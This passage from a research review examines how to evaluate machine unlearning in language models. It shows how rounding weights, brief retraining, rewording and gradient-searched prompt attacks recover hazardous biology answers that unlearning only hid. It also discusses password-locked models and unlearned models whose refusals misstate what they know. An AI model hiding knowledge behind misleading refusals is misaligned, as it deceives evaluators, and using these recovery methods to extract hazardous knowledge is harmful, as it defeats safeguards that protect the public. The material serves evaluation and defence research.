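Suppose the learned version rises from −1.0 to an average of 2.0, and the exposed version from −1.4 to 1.4. The gains are 3.0 and 2.8, so $S$ is 0.2. The learned version's higher starting point doesn't count towards the savings.

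The table gives results for the 192 facts that Zhou reserved for the final test, with three training runs per design. Values are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Comparison | Mean savings (nats) | Runs clearly above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Learned against exposed, main experiment | 0.177 | 3 of 3 |
| Learned against exposed, repeated with three histories | 0.170 | 2 of 3 |
| Wrong against exposed | −0.002 | 0 of 3 |
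| Learned against wrong | 0.171 | 3 of 3 |

An advantage of 0.177 nats means the odds of the right answer grew by an extra factor of $e^{0.177} \approx 1.19$. The learned version reached 90% about 0.69 updates sooner than the exposed version. That is about 18% of the roughly four updates needed to teach the model a completely new fact.

The wrong-answer history tests whether practice at answering questions about Myrorak's element is enough to speed up relearning. This history gave no advantage, which suggests that the savings came from having learned the correct fact. But learning the false answer may have interfered with learning the true one and hidden a benefit from practice.

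Savings stayed between about 0.18 and 0.21 while the gap between the learned and exposed versions' answers shrank and partly grew back. Forgetting, as measured by the model's answers, was therefore a poor predictor of how much easier the fact was to relearn. This advantage had nearly disappeared after 16 updates, so a tester who compared the models only at the end of a long relearning run would have missed it.

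The main weakness is that forgetting was incomplete. When relearning began, the learned version still favoured the right answer by about 0.4 nats more than the exposed version did. Zhou adjusted for this in two ways and the savings remained, though both adjustments rely on assumptions about how a model's starting level affects its later gains. An attempt to force deeper forgetting nearly closed the gap, but only by ruining the model.

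Subtracting starting levels can also hide knowledge. Before training on the other 3,000 facts, the learned version still knew the answers well, so it had almost no room to improve and its savings were −4.89. A negative result therefore can't be interpreted without the starting scores.

Zhou studied ordinary forgetting of made-up facts in one small model, so we can't use the 18% to predict what happens after unlearning. The result does show how small the effect of a single learned fact can be. Zhou needed matched controls and an average over many facts to detect it, so comparing one unlearned fact with one new fact would be unlikely to detect it.

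Zhou had also planned to compare versions only once their answers were practically the same, and set a limit of 0.03 on how much their output probabilities could differ. No version of the experiment met this limit without damaging the model. Even two models with the same history, trained with different random seeds, differed by at least 0.040. An unlearned model can't reasonably be expected to match a model that never learned the facts more closely than two such models match each other.

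### When slow relearning doesn't mean missing facts

A model can also relearn slowly because its weights are hard to train. To see how, take a toy model whose output is the product of two weights, $a$ and $b$. One step of gradient training with learning rate $\eta$ changes the product by an amount of about

$$\eta\, s\,(a^2 + b^2)$$

where $s$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the product. With $a = b = 1$, the bracket is 2. With $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$, it is about 100. Both models compute exactly the same product, yet the first one changes 50 times more slowly.

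*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports a comparable effect in the published *Deep Ignorance* models. The experimenters rewrote some of the weights that control attention between tokens, without changing the model's outputs or its training data. This slowed relearning enough to change which model recovered faster. Some of the original gap could therefore reflect how easy the weights were to train, as well as the text the models were trained on. But the experimenters changed the weights on purpose, so their result doesn't show that filtering has the same effect by accident. It also doesn't weaken the Wikipedia result, because the filtered models didn't recover at all there.

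*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with training that suppresses the unwanted subject throughout pretraining, which made the subject much harder to learn afterwards than filtering alone did. The suppression may have removed some knowledge that got past the filter. If it didn't, the extra delay can't come from missing facts, because filtering alone would already have removed them all. An unlearned model that relearns more slowly than a never-trained one has probably become resistant to training or been damaged, like the model of Xu and colleagues that couldn't learn its forget set even when given it again.

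Resistance to retraining can also exist without any unlearning. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) treats it as a separate property and tests a method that slows training, using both unlearned models and one that still had all its knowledge. The experimenters also took models produced by several well-known unlearning methods and retrained them on hazardous biology, excluding the test questions. None of the methods prevented relearning once the experimenters had tried enough learning rates. A tester who tried only one rate might have mistaken slow relearning for evidence that the knowledge was gone.

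## What the experiments together say about a benchmark score

No recovery test rules out every other explanation for an answer that returns after unlearning, but the tests have different weaknesses. The table compares the six groups of experiments. "Teaching" means the test supplied the answers or clues to them.

| Recovery test | What it adds to the model | Explanation it rules out | What it leaves open |
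|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording hazard questions, or brief training on general text | New wording, or text with few or none of the answers | Teaching, for most of the answers | How well a model without the hazardous knowledge would score |
| Rounding the weights to four bits | Rounding error | Teaching; also a general improvement from rounding, because a never-trained model went through it too | Whether facts that don't return are gone |
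| Reading internal activations | Nothing, since the probe sits outside the model | Changes to the model during the test | Whether the probe learned to pick the more plausible option |
| Retraining on other removed facts | Hundreds of facts that don't imply the tested ones | Direct teaching of the tested facts | Whether patterns in the questions helped |
| Training on fictional authors | Questions about other authors | Recall, because the model had never met any of them | Whether format practice, patterns in the options or shared facts raised the score |
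| Giving unlearned and never-trained models the same retraining | The same text for both | Anything the text would teach both models | Whether the two models are equally easy to train |

Rounding gives the clearest evidence of stored facts, but the tests with fictional authors show that a benchmark score can also rise when the model has nothing to recall.

Translation, rounding and training on a different hazardous subject all brought back removed answers without supplying them. The simplest explanation is that the weights still held those answers. Explaining all the results without stored facts would require a new explanation for almost every test.

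The experiments mostly used different models and facts, so a strong control in one doesn't necessarily make up for a weak one in another. RMU comes closest to a complete case. Its effects didn't hold up after rounding, training on general biology or retraining on other removed facts, although these weren't all tested on the same model.

### Storage and access both affect the score

Unlearning lowered the benchmark score, and a procedure that contained none of the answers then raised it, often close to the original level. The answers must therefore have been in the weights while the score was low. If the original and unlearned models held nearly the same facts, their scores differed because unlearning changed the model's ability to use those facts in the benchmark's format.

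We can add this to the simple formula for a four-option test. Let $s$ be the share of the tested facts that the model has stored, and $a$ the share of those stored facts that it can use in the test. If it guesses on everything else, its expected score is

$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{3}{4}\,s\,a$$

The score depends only on the product $s\,a$. A model that has stored nothing and a model that has stored everything but can use none of it both score 25%.

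RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions to 29.9%, which corresponds to a product of 0.065. Training on ten passages of general biology raised the score to 61.6%, a product of 0.49. If the passages taught none of the answers, $s$ must have been at least 0.49 before that training, so $a$ was at most $0.065/0.49 = 0.13$. The unlearned model could use at most about one in eight of the facts it had stored. The exact figure assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, which isn't quite true of these questions, but no plausible correction would make $a$ close to 1.

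One clean case is enough to show that access affects scores, but it doesn't show that facts remain intact whenever a model scores low after unlearning. When Deeb and Roger removed random birthdays with gradient difference, hardly any could be recovered, and some newer methods also allow little recovery. The experiments show that we can't use a benchmark score to distinguish these models from ones that have only lost access to the facts.

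### Why correct answers are better evidence than wrong ones

To answer correctly without luck or clues, a model must have the information and be able to carry it through to the output. A model that scores well above what guessing and clues would produce therefore has accessible knowledge, but one that scores at chance may either lack the information or have it and be unable to output it.

How much we should learn from a low score depends on what happened to the model before the test. The following figures are invented. Suppose we think it equally likely that a model has a set of facts or lacks them. A model that lacks them scores at chance 95% of the time. An ordinary model that has them scores at chance only 5% of the time, because nobody has tried to make it fail. A score at chance then raises the probability that the facts are missing from 50% to

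$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.05} = 95\%$$

Now suppose a developer has trained the model until its score fell. Models that went through this and still have the facts might score at chance 90% of the time, because the developer kept adjusting the method until they did. The same score now gives a probability of only

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.90} = 51\%$$

If an ordinary model scores low on WMDP, it is reasonable to infer that the model lacks the knowledge tested. The same inference fails for a model unlearned with RMU, even when the questions and the score are the same. The unlearning training targeted the score, so a low score can hardly distinguish knowledge that was removed from knowledge that was blocked.

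High scores need a qualification too, because 25% is often the wrong baseline. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, tested how far someone could get on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks without the ability that each is supposed to measure. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner.) They trained simple classifiers to predict the right option from surface features of the question, mostly single words and pairs of words. To compare benchmarks with different numbers of options, they used Cohen's kappa:

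$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the classifier's accuracy and $P_e$ is the accuracy expected from guessing. A classifier that gets 70% of two-option questions right has a kappa of 0.4.

On several benchmarks the classifiers did much better than guessing, although they can't reason about law or causes from word counts. Language models scored about as well on these benchmarks as on the others, so these weren't simply the easy ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues also found that some language models did better on questions the classifiers had got right. This suggests that the models used similar clues, but the researchers describe the evidence as inconclusive.

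None of the 19 is an unlearning benchmark, and each uses the same set of answers for all its questions, so the result doesn't carry over directly to WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues provide more direct evidence, having found that models could often pick the right WMDP answer without seeing the question. On 1,273 questions, luck typically moves a guessing model's score by about 1.2 points. The RMU model's 29.9% is 4.9 points above the 25% expected from guessing, about four times that variation, which is too far to be luck. The difference could still come entirely from clues in the answer choices, so it doesn't establish that the model could use any hazardous knowledge.

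### What makes a benchmark a valid test of knowledge

According to *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), for a test to be valid, the attribute it is meant to measure must exist, and variation in that attribute must cause variation in the scores.

The recovery experiments show that scores depend on access to stored knowledge as well as on the knowledge itself. If stored knowledge is the attribute being measured, this second cause doesn't make the test invalid on this account. A car's fuel gauge also drops when someone disconnects the sensor, but it still measures fuel because the amount of fuel normally moves the needle.

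The recovery experiments therefore do not show whether the amount of knowledge a model has stored also affects its score. The best evidence that it does comes from the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data. Those models scored lower on WMDP mainly because they had stored less.

So WMDP meets both conditions for stored knowledge, yet models that had kept most of the knowledge it tests scored near chance. The definition can allow this without being too lenient, because it concerns differences in scores, and the cause of a difference depends on which models we compare. A filtered and an unfiltered model differ greatly in what they store, which explains most of the gap in their scores. A model stores nearly the same knowledge before and after RMU, so most of that gap comes from a change in access. WMDP can therefore support a conclusion about stored knowledge in the first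 comparison but not in the second.

A researcher who checks only whether benchmark scores correlate with other signs of knowledge could easily miss this. In ordinary models, stored and accessible knowledge probably rise and fall together, because a model that has read more about a subject can usually answer more questions about it. A benchmark score could correlate almost perfectly with stored knowledge across a hundred ordinary models and still be a poor measure of it in an unlearned model, because unlearning can make knowledge inaccessible without removing it.

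Correlations between benchmarks are also hard to interpret. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. If knowledge and reasoning were separate abilities and the benchmarks measured them well, two knowledge benchmarks should agree more closely with each other than with a reasoning benchmark, but often they didn't. In some cases, benchmarks with the same answer format or task structure agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing.

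One explanation is that better models tend to be better at everything, so their rankings look alike even on good tests of different abilities. Desai and colleagues also had to group benchmarks under broad labels, because many benchmark developers don't state precisely what they are measuring. Either way, an unlearned model's low score on a second knowledge benchmark with the same format adds little evidence that the facts are gone, because a block on that format could lower both scores.

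Borsboom and colleagues argue that research on validity should study the processes by which an attribute affects the scores, instead of how the attribute relates to other attributes. Recovery tests do this fairly directly. The tester alters something between the stored fact and the marked answer, such as the wording, a direction in the activations or the precision of the weights, and checks whether the score changes. A benchmark alone covers only the last step of that process.

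### If knowing means answering when asked

All of this assumes that the benchmark should measure stored knowledge. Someone could reply that knowing a fact just means giving the answer when asked. On this view, the unlearned model didn't know that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, because it didn't give that answer, and the benchmark scored it correctly. Rounding or retraining then produced a different model that did know, and its correct answer doesn't make the first model's score wrong.

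This position is reasonable. It matches how we grade exams, where nobody gets marks for a fact they would have remembered with a better hint. It also avoids claims about the contents of billions of weights that nobody can read directly. And for many practical purposes, it makes no difference whether a model has an answer it never gives.

The words "when asked" cause a problem because a model's answer can depend on how the question is asked. One of Doshi and Stickland's unlearned models failed almost all the biology questions in English but answered many of them in Hindi with the same weights, so on this reading it both knew and didn't know those answers. The reading could be revised to say that a model knows a fact if some ordinary way of asking brings out the answer. But a fixed list of English questions tests only a few of those ways, so a low score can understate what the model knows even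 by the revised definition.

The position also can't explain the recoveries. Rounding raised an unlearned model's score on Harry Potter but lowered the score of a model that had never been trained on the novels. To explain the difference, we have to refer to something in the weights that the models' earlier answers didn't show.

Which reading to use therefore depends on what the score is for. A company that wants a model to answer customers' questions needs to measure accessible knowledge, because facts that the model holds but never states don't help customers. Accessible knowledge is also the right thing to measure for a hazardous subject if the public can only send prompts to the model and the test covers the prompts people might try.

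A company that publishes a model's weights has to care about the knowledge stored in them, because others can round, edit and retrain them. So does a company that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model. A developer who promises to delete someone's records has to remove them from the weights, and making the model decline to recite them is not enough.

Many specialists in educational testing treat validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a score, whereas Borsboom and colleagues treat it as a property of the test. Researchers studying unlearning can use both views. Borsboom and colleagues' causal account helps them identify what can change a WMDP score, and the other view helps them judge whether a particular conclusion is justified given those causes. For an unlearned model, they can justifiably conclude that it won't answer these questions in this format, but not that it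 no longer contains the answers.

Benchmark developers could prevent some of the confusion by stating which kind of knowledge they mean. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. By their judgment, 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured its target. Two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately. Still, the ambiguity of "knowledge" looks like part of a wider problem.

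### Facts that ordinary models hold but don't state

Lessons from unlearning may not apply to benchmarks in general, because unlearned models are artificial. Developers trained them to fail on particular questions, so it isn't surprising that their scores are misleading. An ordinary model's answers may simply reflect what it has learned.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this in three ordinary models with seven to nine billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They asked roughly 1,700 questions about who someone married, which company made a product, which label an artist recorded for and who wrote a book. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing.

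They measured knowledge by whether the model ranks right answers above wrong ones. Take every pair that consists of a right answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde{a}$, and call the set of pairs $\Omega$. If $S$ is some way of scoring answers with the model, its knowledge of the fact is the share of pairs that $S$ puts in the right order:

$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\,\tilde{a})\,\in\,\Omega} \mathbf{1}\big[S(a) > S(\tilde{a})\big]$$

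The bracket equals 1 when the right answer scores higher and 0 otherwise. The same formula works for scores based on the model's output or on its activations. Gekhman and colleagues call the difference between the two results hidden knowledge.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW has an engine that is also called the B58. The candidates were two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. Ranking the answers by probability put three pairs in the right order. When the experimenters asked Gemma whether each answer was true and ranked the answers by how strongly it agreed, five pairs were in the right order. A linear probe on Gemma's activations ordered all eight correctly.

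Across the three models, the probe's ranking was on average 40% better than the best ranking from the outputs, though the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, but the model did not produce it in 1,000 attempts. That share fell to 7.2% when the answer was also required to have a probability below 1%.

The probe could have learned something other than the facts. Its training examples were mostly correct answers that the model gave as its first choice, paired with wrong answers drawn at random. A probe that learned to prefer answers to which the model assigns high probability would have done well on those examples. But it would have ranked the answers the model didn't produce low, so this shortcut can't explain the 9%. A preference for names that sound right for the question could explain some of it.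 Training a second probe on a model that lacks the facts would show how much.

The probe can also rank an answer first without assigning it a high probability of being correct. It gave "Volvo Buses" only 0.47. It gave "Volvo" 0.08, barely above the 0.07 for "BMW Group".

The objection is still partly right, because the effect in ordinary models is much smaller. When the three models generated answers in the usual way, they got an average of 21% of the questions right. When the probe chose among all the candidates, including correct answers that the model had never produced, accuracy rose to 32%. Even with this help, about two thirds of the answers were wrong. RMU, by contrast, had hidden most of what Zephyr-7B could answer about hazardous biology.

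Calderon and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models. Together, the two studies suggest that ordinary models also hold facts they don't state, though a low score is much better evidence of missing knowledge in an ordinary model than in an unlearned one. Unlearning made this normal flaw in knowledge tests much worse because it trained models directly on the gap between the facts they hold and the facts they state.

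### What it means for a fact to be stored

Whether a fact is "stored" is a matter of degree, because the recoveries took very different amounts of effort. Some answers returned after a change of wording, others after rounding or ten short passages, and a few only after long retraining with the right text. Enough of the right training will make any model give any answer, so at some point the tester is teaching the model a fact rather than recovering it.

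Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, zero mutual information, is precise but ignores how much effort it takes to recover the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* with the example of intercepted encrypted messages. In standard information theory, the messages carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decode them, even though they are useless to anyone else.

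They therefore measure information relative to a class of decoders, $V$, which contains the methods of prediction that someone is able to use. Let $Y$ be the answer and $X$ the evidence. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the evidence is the average prediction loss of the best decoder in the class:

$$H_V(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in V}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big]$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that decoder $f$ gives to the right answer after seeing $X$. Usable information is the amount by which the evidence reduces the loss:

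$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for no evidence. If $V$ contains every possible decoder, this equals ordinary mutual information.

Suppose every question in a benchmark has two options, A and B, and a model's activations for each question contain two numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. The right option is A when the numbers match and B when they differ.

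| First number | Second number | Right option | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | A | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | B | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | B | −1 |

Without evidence, the uncertainty is one bit. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the numbers. Any weights that favour A for (1, 1) count equally against A for (−1, −1), so the probe does best by giving both options even odds. Its uncertainty is still one bit, and the usable information is $1 - 1 = 0$ bits. A decoder that can multiply the numbers gets every question right from the same activations, so its usable information is $1 - 0 = 1$ bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding of an answer can carry a lot of total information but little that a linear predictor can use.

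If someone multiplies the two numbers first and gives the linear probe the product, it also gets every answer right. Processing can never increase ordinary mutual information, but as Xu and colleagues point out, it can increase usable information. Decoding a message does this, and so does rounding an unlearned model's weights, which can make information in them retrievable with a simple question.

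On this view, stored and accessible knowledge differ only in degree. A benchmark uses one of the weakest decoders, which presents each question in a fixed format and records the model's choice. Decoders that can reword the question, use a probe or retrain the model for a hundred steps are stronger. After RMU, the benchmark's decoder recovered almost none of the answers, but one only slightly stronger recovered most of them. The filtered models had much less knowledge for either decoder to recover.

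A stronger decoder isn't always a better test, though. Each question has only one right answer, so a decoder powerful enough to memorise a list of answers could recognise each question from the model's activations and answer it correctly, even if the model knew none of the answers. The prompts and retraining texts in recovery tests could also supply answers the model doesn't know, so a never-trained control is still necessary.

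Stored knowledge has a clear meaning once we say who is looking for it and with what means. Roger gives the example of a model that reveals hazardous information only when given a password. Someone without the password could get almost no usable information from it, and for them the model might be as safe as one that never learned the material. The developer, who knows the password, can get all the information. On a benchmark run without the password, this model would score the same as one that had lost the information.

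## How an unlearning evaluation should define and score removal

A developer who says a model has unlearned something may mean that users will no longer see it, or that nobody could ever recover it. These claims need different evidence, so evaluators should first state which one they are testing.

### Four meanings of "removed"

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Silence in ordinary use | Questions in many wordings and formats, with several sampled answers to each | A company whose chatbot must not recite a book |
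| Resistance to recovery within a stated effort | Recovery tests with stated limits on access, text and computing | A developer who wants to keep hazardous knowledge from malicious users |
| Equivalence to a never-trained model | The same tests, including recovery tests, on a model trained without the forget set | A person whose records a developer must delete, or an author who objects to the training itself |
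| No information left in the weights | An argument from how the developer produced the weights, since failed attacks can't prove it | A developer who publishes weights and must rule out methods that nobody has invented yet |

In their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) similarly match the depth of removal to the threat. They think suppressing outputs is enough for copyrighted text, because the person complaining can usually show only what the model reproduces. They think personal data requires changing the model's internal representations, because an attacker may retrain the model or test whether it was trained on a particular record. For hazardous knowledge, they require the unlearned model to be equivalent to a retrained one, and they found no method that achieves this.

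Their matches rest on a judgement about security, not a reading of the law, and two are open to doubt. Suppressing a model's output does nothing for an author who objects to the training itself. For hazardous knowledge, equivalence to a retrained model can be unnecessary, since a model that users reach only through prompts may be safe enough without it. It can also be insufficient, because the retrained model may have learned the same hazard from documents that the developer kept.

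A later claim can be true while an earlier one is false. Suppose a fact appears only in the forget set. A never-trained model's weights can't depend on it, so if unlearning produces exactly the same distribution of weights, the unlearned weights hold no information about the fact. That meets the zero-mutual-information condition of Deeb and Roger. But if the fact also appears in an article that the developer kept, the never-trained model may have learned it and may output it. The third claim can then be true while the first and fourth are false. Conversely, replacing all the weights with random numbers removes the information without producing anything like a never-trained model.

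Matching outputs is also a weaker criterion for removal than matching weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues trained a bilingual model to copy an English-only one until their outputs were almost the same, but the bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it.

### Reserving the word for one of them

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, argue that only the third claim deserves the name. They call a procedure approximate unlearning if

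$$\text{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

Here $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, $\Theta_R$ the never-trained one, and $\mathcal{L}$ the distribution of models that random training can produce. $\text{Dist}$ may compare weights or behaviour, and $\tau$ is the tolerance. One common version comes from research on privacy. For every possible outcome $S$, it requires

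$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta$$

and the same with the two models exchanged. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, if a never-trained model shows some behaviour half the time, the unlearned model may show it at most 55% of the time.

By this standard, most of what researchers call unlearning does not qualify. Yoon and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression, RMU as obfuscation, the replacement of Harry Potter's distinctive terms as editing, and trained refusal as alignment. They also find that benchmarks differ in whether they compare the unlearned model with one never trained on the target data. TOFU includes this comparison, but some later studies use its questions without it. MUSE uses the comparison for its privacy measure but treats lower verbatim and factual scores as better. RWKU and WMDP have no never-trained model.

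The definition covers skills as well as facts. Suppose a developer trained a model on mathematical solutions written by another company's model without permission, and now has to delete them. The developer could train the model to refuse those problems and score perfectly on a test that contains only them, but any general improvement in mathematics from the solutions would remain. A proper test would use new problems and measure whether the model solves more of them than a model never trained on those solutions.

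Yoon and colleagues consider the objection that "unlearning" can reasonably mean keeping a model from giving dangerous help. They agree that the goal is worthwhile, but point out that someone has to decide what it covers. A developer who wants a model to forget bomb-making must choose whether to include ordinary chemistry, and no list of training documents settles that.

Others hold that a model has forgotten enough if it never answers. Yoon and colleagues agree when the aim is only to control outputs, but not when forgetting has to survive retraining or rounding of the model's weights. Some object that nobody can afford to retrain a large model. Yoon and colleagues reply that a developer should then name a substitute or make a weaker claim.

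A harder objection is that the never-trained model may be the wrong target. It may invent an answer where it lacks the fact, or know the fact from another source. Yoon and colleagues reply that deleting a dataset is only meant to produce a model equivalent to the never-trained one. This is right for a deletion request, but equivalence alone can't protect anyone from hazardous knowledge that is also in the retained data. A developer concerned with such knowledge therefore has a reason to choose a claim other than equivalence.

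They are willing to keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term if qualifiers such as "data unlearning" also specify what counts as evidence. That seems the most practical outcome, because many papers and benchmarks already use the word in their titles. Stating what an evaluation claims to show avoids most of the confusion, whatever the method is called.

### What current suites check

Several recent suites go beyond a single benchmark score. OpenUnlearning (Dorna and colleagues) tests the measures themselves. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) extends the hazard benchmark into WMDP++, which adds attacks and safe questions on neighbouring topics. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) runs unlearned models as agents that reason in steps and call tools such as a search engine. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an unlearned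 model's answers acknowledge that the knowledge is missing.

| Suite | What it checks | Never-trained model | Retraining as a recovery test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenUnlearning | Whether a measure detects knowledge and stays reliable | Yes | Yes |
| WMDP++ | Extraction by prompts, and damage to nearby safe knowledge | No | No |
| K-Bench | Whether the answer appears anywhere in an agent's work | In a comparison of five methods | No |
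| *Unlearners Can Lie* | Whether refusals are genuine and stable | No | No |

Dorna and colleagues tested twelve measures on TOFU with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They checked how well each measure detects knowledge and how well its results hold up after relearning and after the model's weights are rounded to four bits. In every column of the table, 1 is the best value.

| Measure | Detects knowledge | Rounding | Relearning | Overall |
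|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (Min-K) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Extraction strength measures how little of an answer the model needs to see before it completes the rest. Exact memorisation is the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly. Membership inference uses the probabilities of a text's tokens to infer whether the model was trained on that text. It detects knowledge well in this experiment, but its result often changes after rounding, so a developer shouldn't rely on it alone to show that personal data is gone.

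The suite's overall score favours measures of stored knowledge over measures of accessible knowledge. Suppose an unlearned model can't give an answer until its weights are rounded. A measure that goes from low to high after the rounding is correct about accessible knowledge both times, but the suite marks it down because the fact was in the weights from the start. An evaluator who tests only whether the model gives the answer in ordinary use has no reason to avoid such a measure.

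### Attacks and neighbouring questions

WMDP++ takes the highest accuracy achieved by any of three prompt attacks. One uses the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens that raises accuracy, and the other two work through conversation. The suite also has 100 "boundary" questions per subject, which GPT-5.2 wrote to be safe but close to the hazardous topics. The table gives some of the biology results.

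| Model | Direct questions | Strongest attack | MMLU | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69.1% | – | 60.1% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 40.2% | 26% |
| Llama-3-8B, SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 37.1% | 29% |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.9% | – | 58.7% | 98% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 31.7% | 36.4% | 57.6% | 47% |
| Zephyr-7B, ELM | 26.6% | 54.1% | 52.8% | 28% |

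SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference, and ELM suppresses the words that would mark the model as an expert in the subject. On Llama, RMU and SimNPO differ by about one point on direct questions and by 32 points under the strongest attack.

This result doesn't support Diamant and colleagues' inference that RMU erases knowledge robustly. The Llama model had lost 20 points on MMLU and scored at chance on safe biology, so it may have been too damaged for any prompt to help. The Zephyr model was the version that RMU's developers released, and Łucki and colleagues had already recovered much more from it, both with a prefix and with ten passages of general biology. The "strongest attack" in WMDP++ is therefore only the strongest of three prompt attacks as one team ran them.

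The boundary questions detect damage that MMLU misses. After RMU, Zephyr's score fell one point on MMLU and 51 points on the boundary questions. Some of that lost knowledge may again still be in the model but harder to access. After ELM, Zephyr answered 28% of the boundary questions correctly, but 93% when other boundary questions and their answers came first. The questions may also be easy, since the original models got nearly all of them right. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only language models checked the biology ones.

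### Agents, formats and honest answers

Yu and colleagues invented 5,000 people, each with a date of birth, address, occupation and employer, and made 1,000 of them the forget set. They put these details in the agent's model weights, its prompt or a store it could search. They then looked for the forget set's details in the agent's reasoning, tool calls, tool results, retrieved passages and final answer, and in a summary they requested afterwards.

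In their most striking results, a Llama agent with the details in its prompt and searchable store revealed them on 22–86% of questions, while tests of the weights found nothing. This matters to anyone auditing a whole product, but it isn't a failure of unlearning, because changing the weights can't delete a record from a database.

The results for details in the weights are more directly relevant to removal. Before any unlearning, the Llama agent gave the secret in its final answer on 15% of questions and somewhere in its work on 68%, mostly in the summary. An evaluator who read only final answers would have underestimated how much the original model could reveal.

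Results for one of the unlearned models differ widely between formats. Yu and colleagues trained this model, a version of Llama, to say "I don't know" about the forgotten people and compared it with a never-trained model. The fractions in the table come from applying the recovery fraction's formula to their scores.

| Test | Original model | Refusal-trained model | Never-trained model | Fraction |
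|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, secret found anywhere (with partial credit) | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Direct questions, recall of the answer | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Four options | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.94 |

The agent test suggests complete removal, and the multiple-choice test suggests almost none. The agent test is misleading because the unlearned model failed to complete 98% of its runs, compared with 46% for the original model. The never-trained model scored 11%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so an evaluator who assumed 25% instead of testing a control would have miscalculated the fraction removed.

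A refusal can look like honesty as well as forgetting. Gu and colleagues found that a refusal-trained model often declined questions about hazardous biology but still picked many of the right options. They also asked every refused question a second time. After RMU followed by refusal training, the model declined 63% of questions the first time but only 26% both times. With their own method, which pushes the activations for forget texts towards a direction associated with refusal instead of RMU's random direction, the model declined 61% the first time and 45% both times.

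They then added "I don't know" as a fifth option. Models unlearned with gradient-ascent methods often chose it, but they chose the fifth option about as often when it read "I like the weather in California" instead. When the experimenters shuffled the options, the NPO-unlearned model picked "I don't know" 19% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 18% of the time, both close to the 20% expected from guessing. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, the models' avoidance of the first four letters would have looked like awareness that they lacked the answer.

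Honest refusal is useful to a person asking about medicine, but it can conflict with equivalence to a model that was never trained on the removed subjects. A never-trained model often makes up an answer. If an unlearned model instead refuses on exactly those subjects, an observer can infer what the developer removed. An evaluation should therefore score honesty separately from removal.

### Designing the questions and the controls

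Test questions should be independent of one another and of any text used for retraining. Near-duplicates let a recovery test supply answers, and they also make the sample look larger than it is. If questions come in groups of $m$ and results within a group correlate at $\rho$, then $n$ questions carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. TOFU's largest forget set has 400 questions, 20 for each author. With a correlation of 0.2, chosen here for illustration, they are worth about 83. Items that models can answer from the options alone belong in a separate group, because some of them still measure knowledge.

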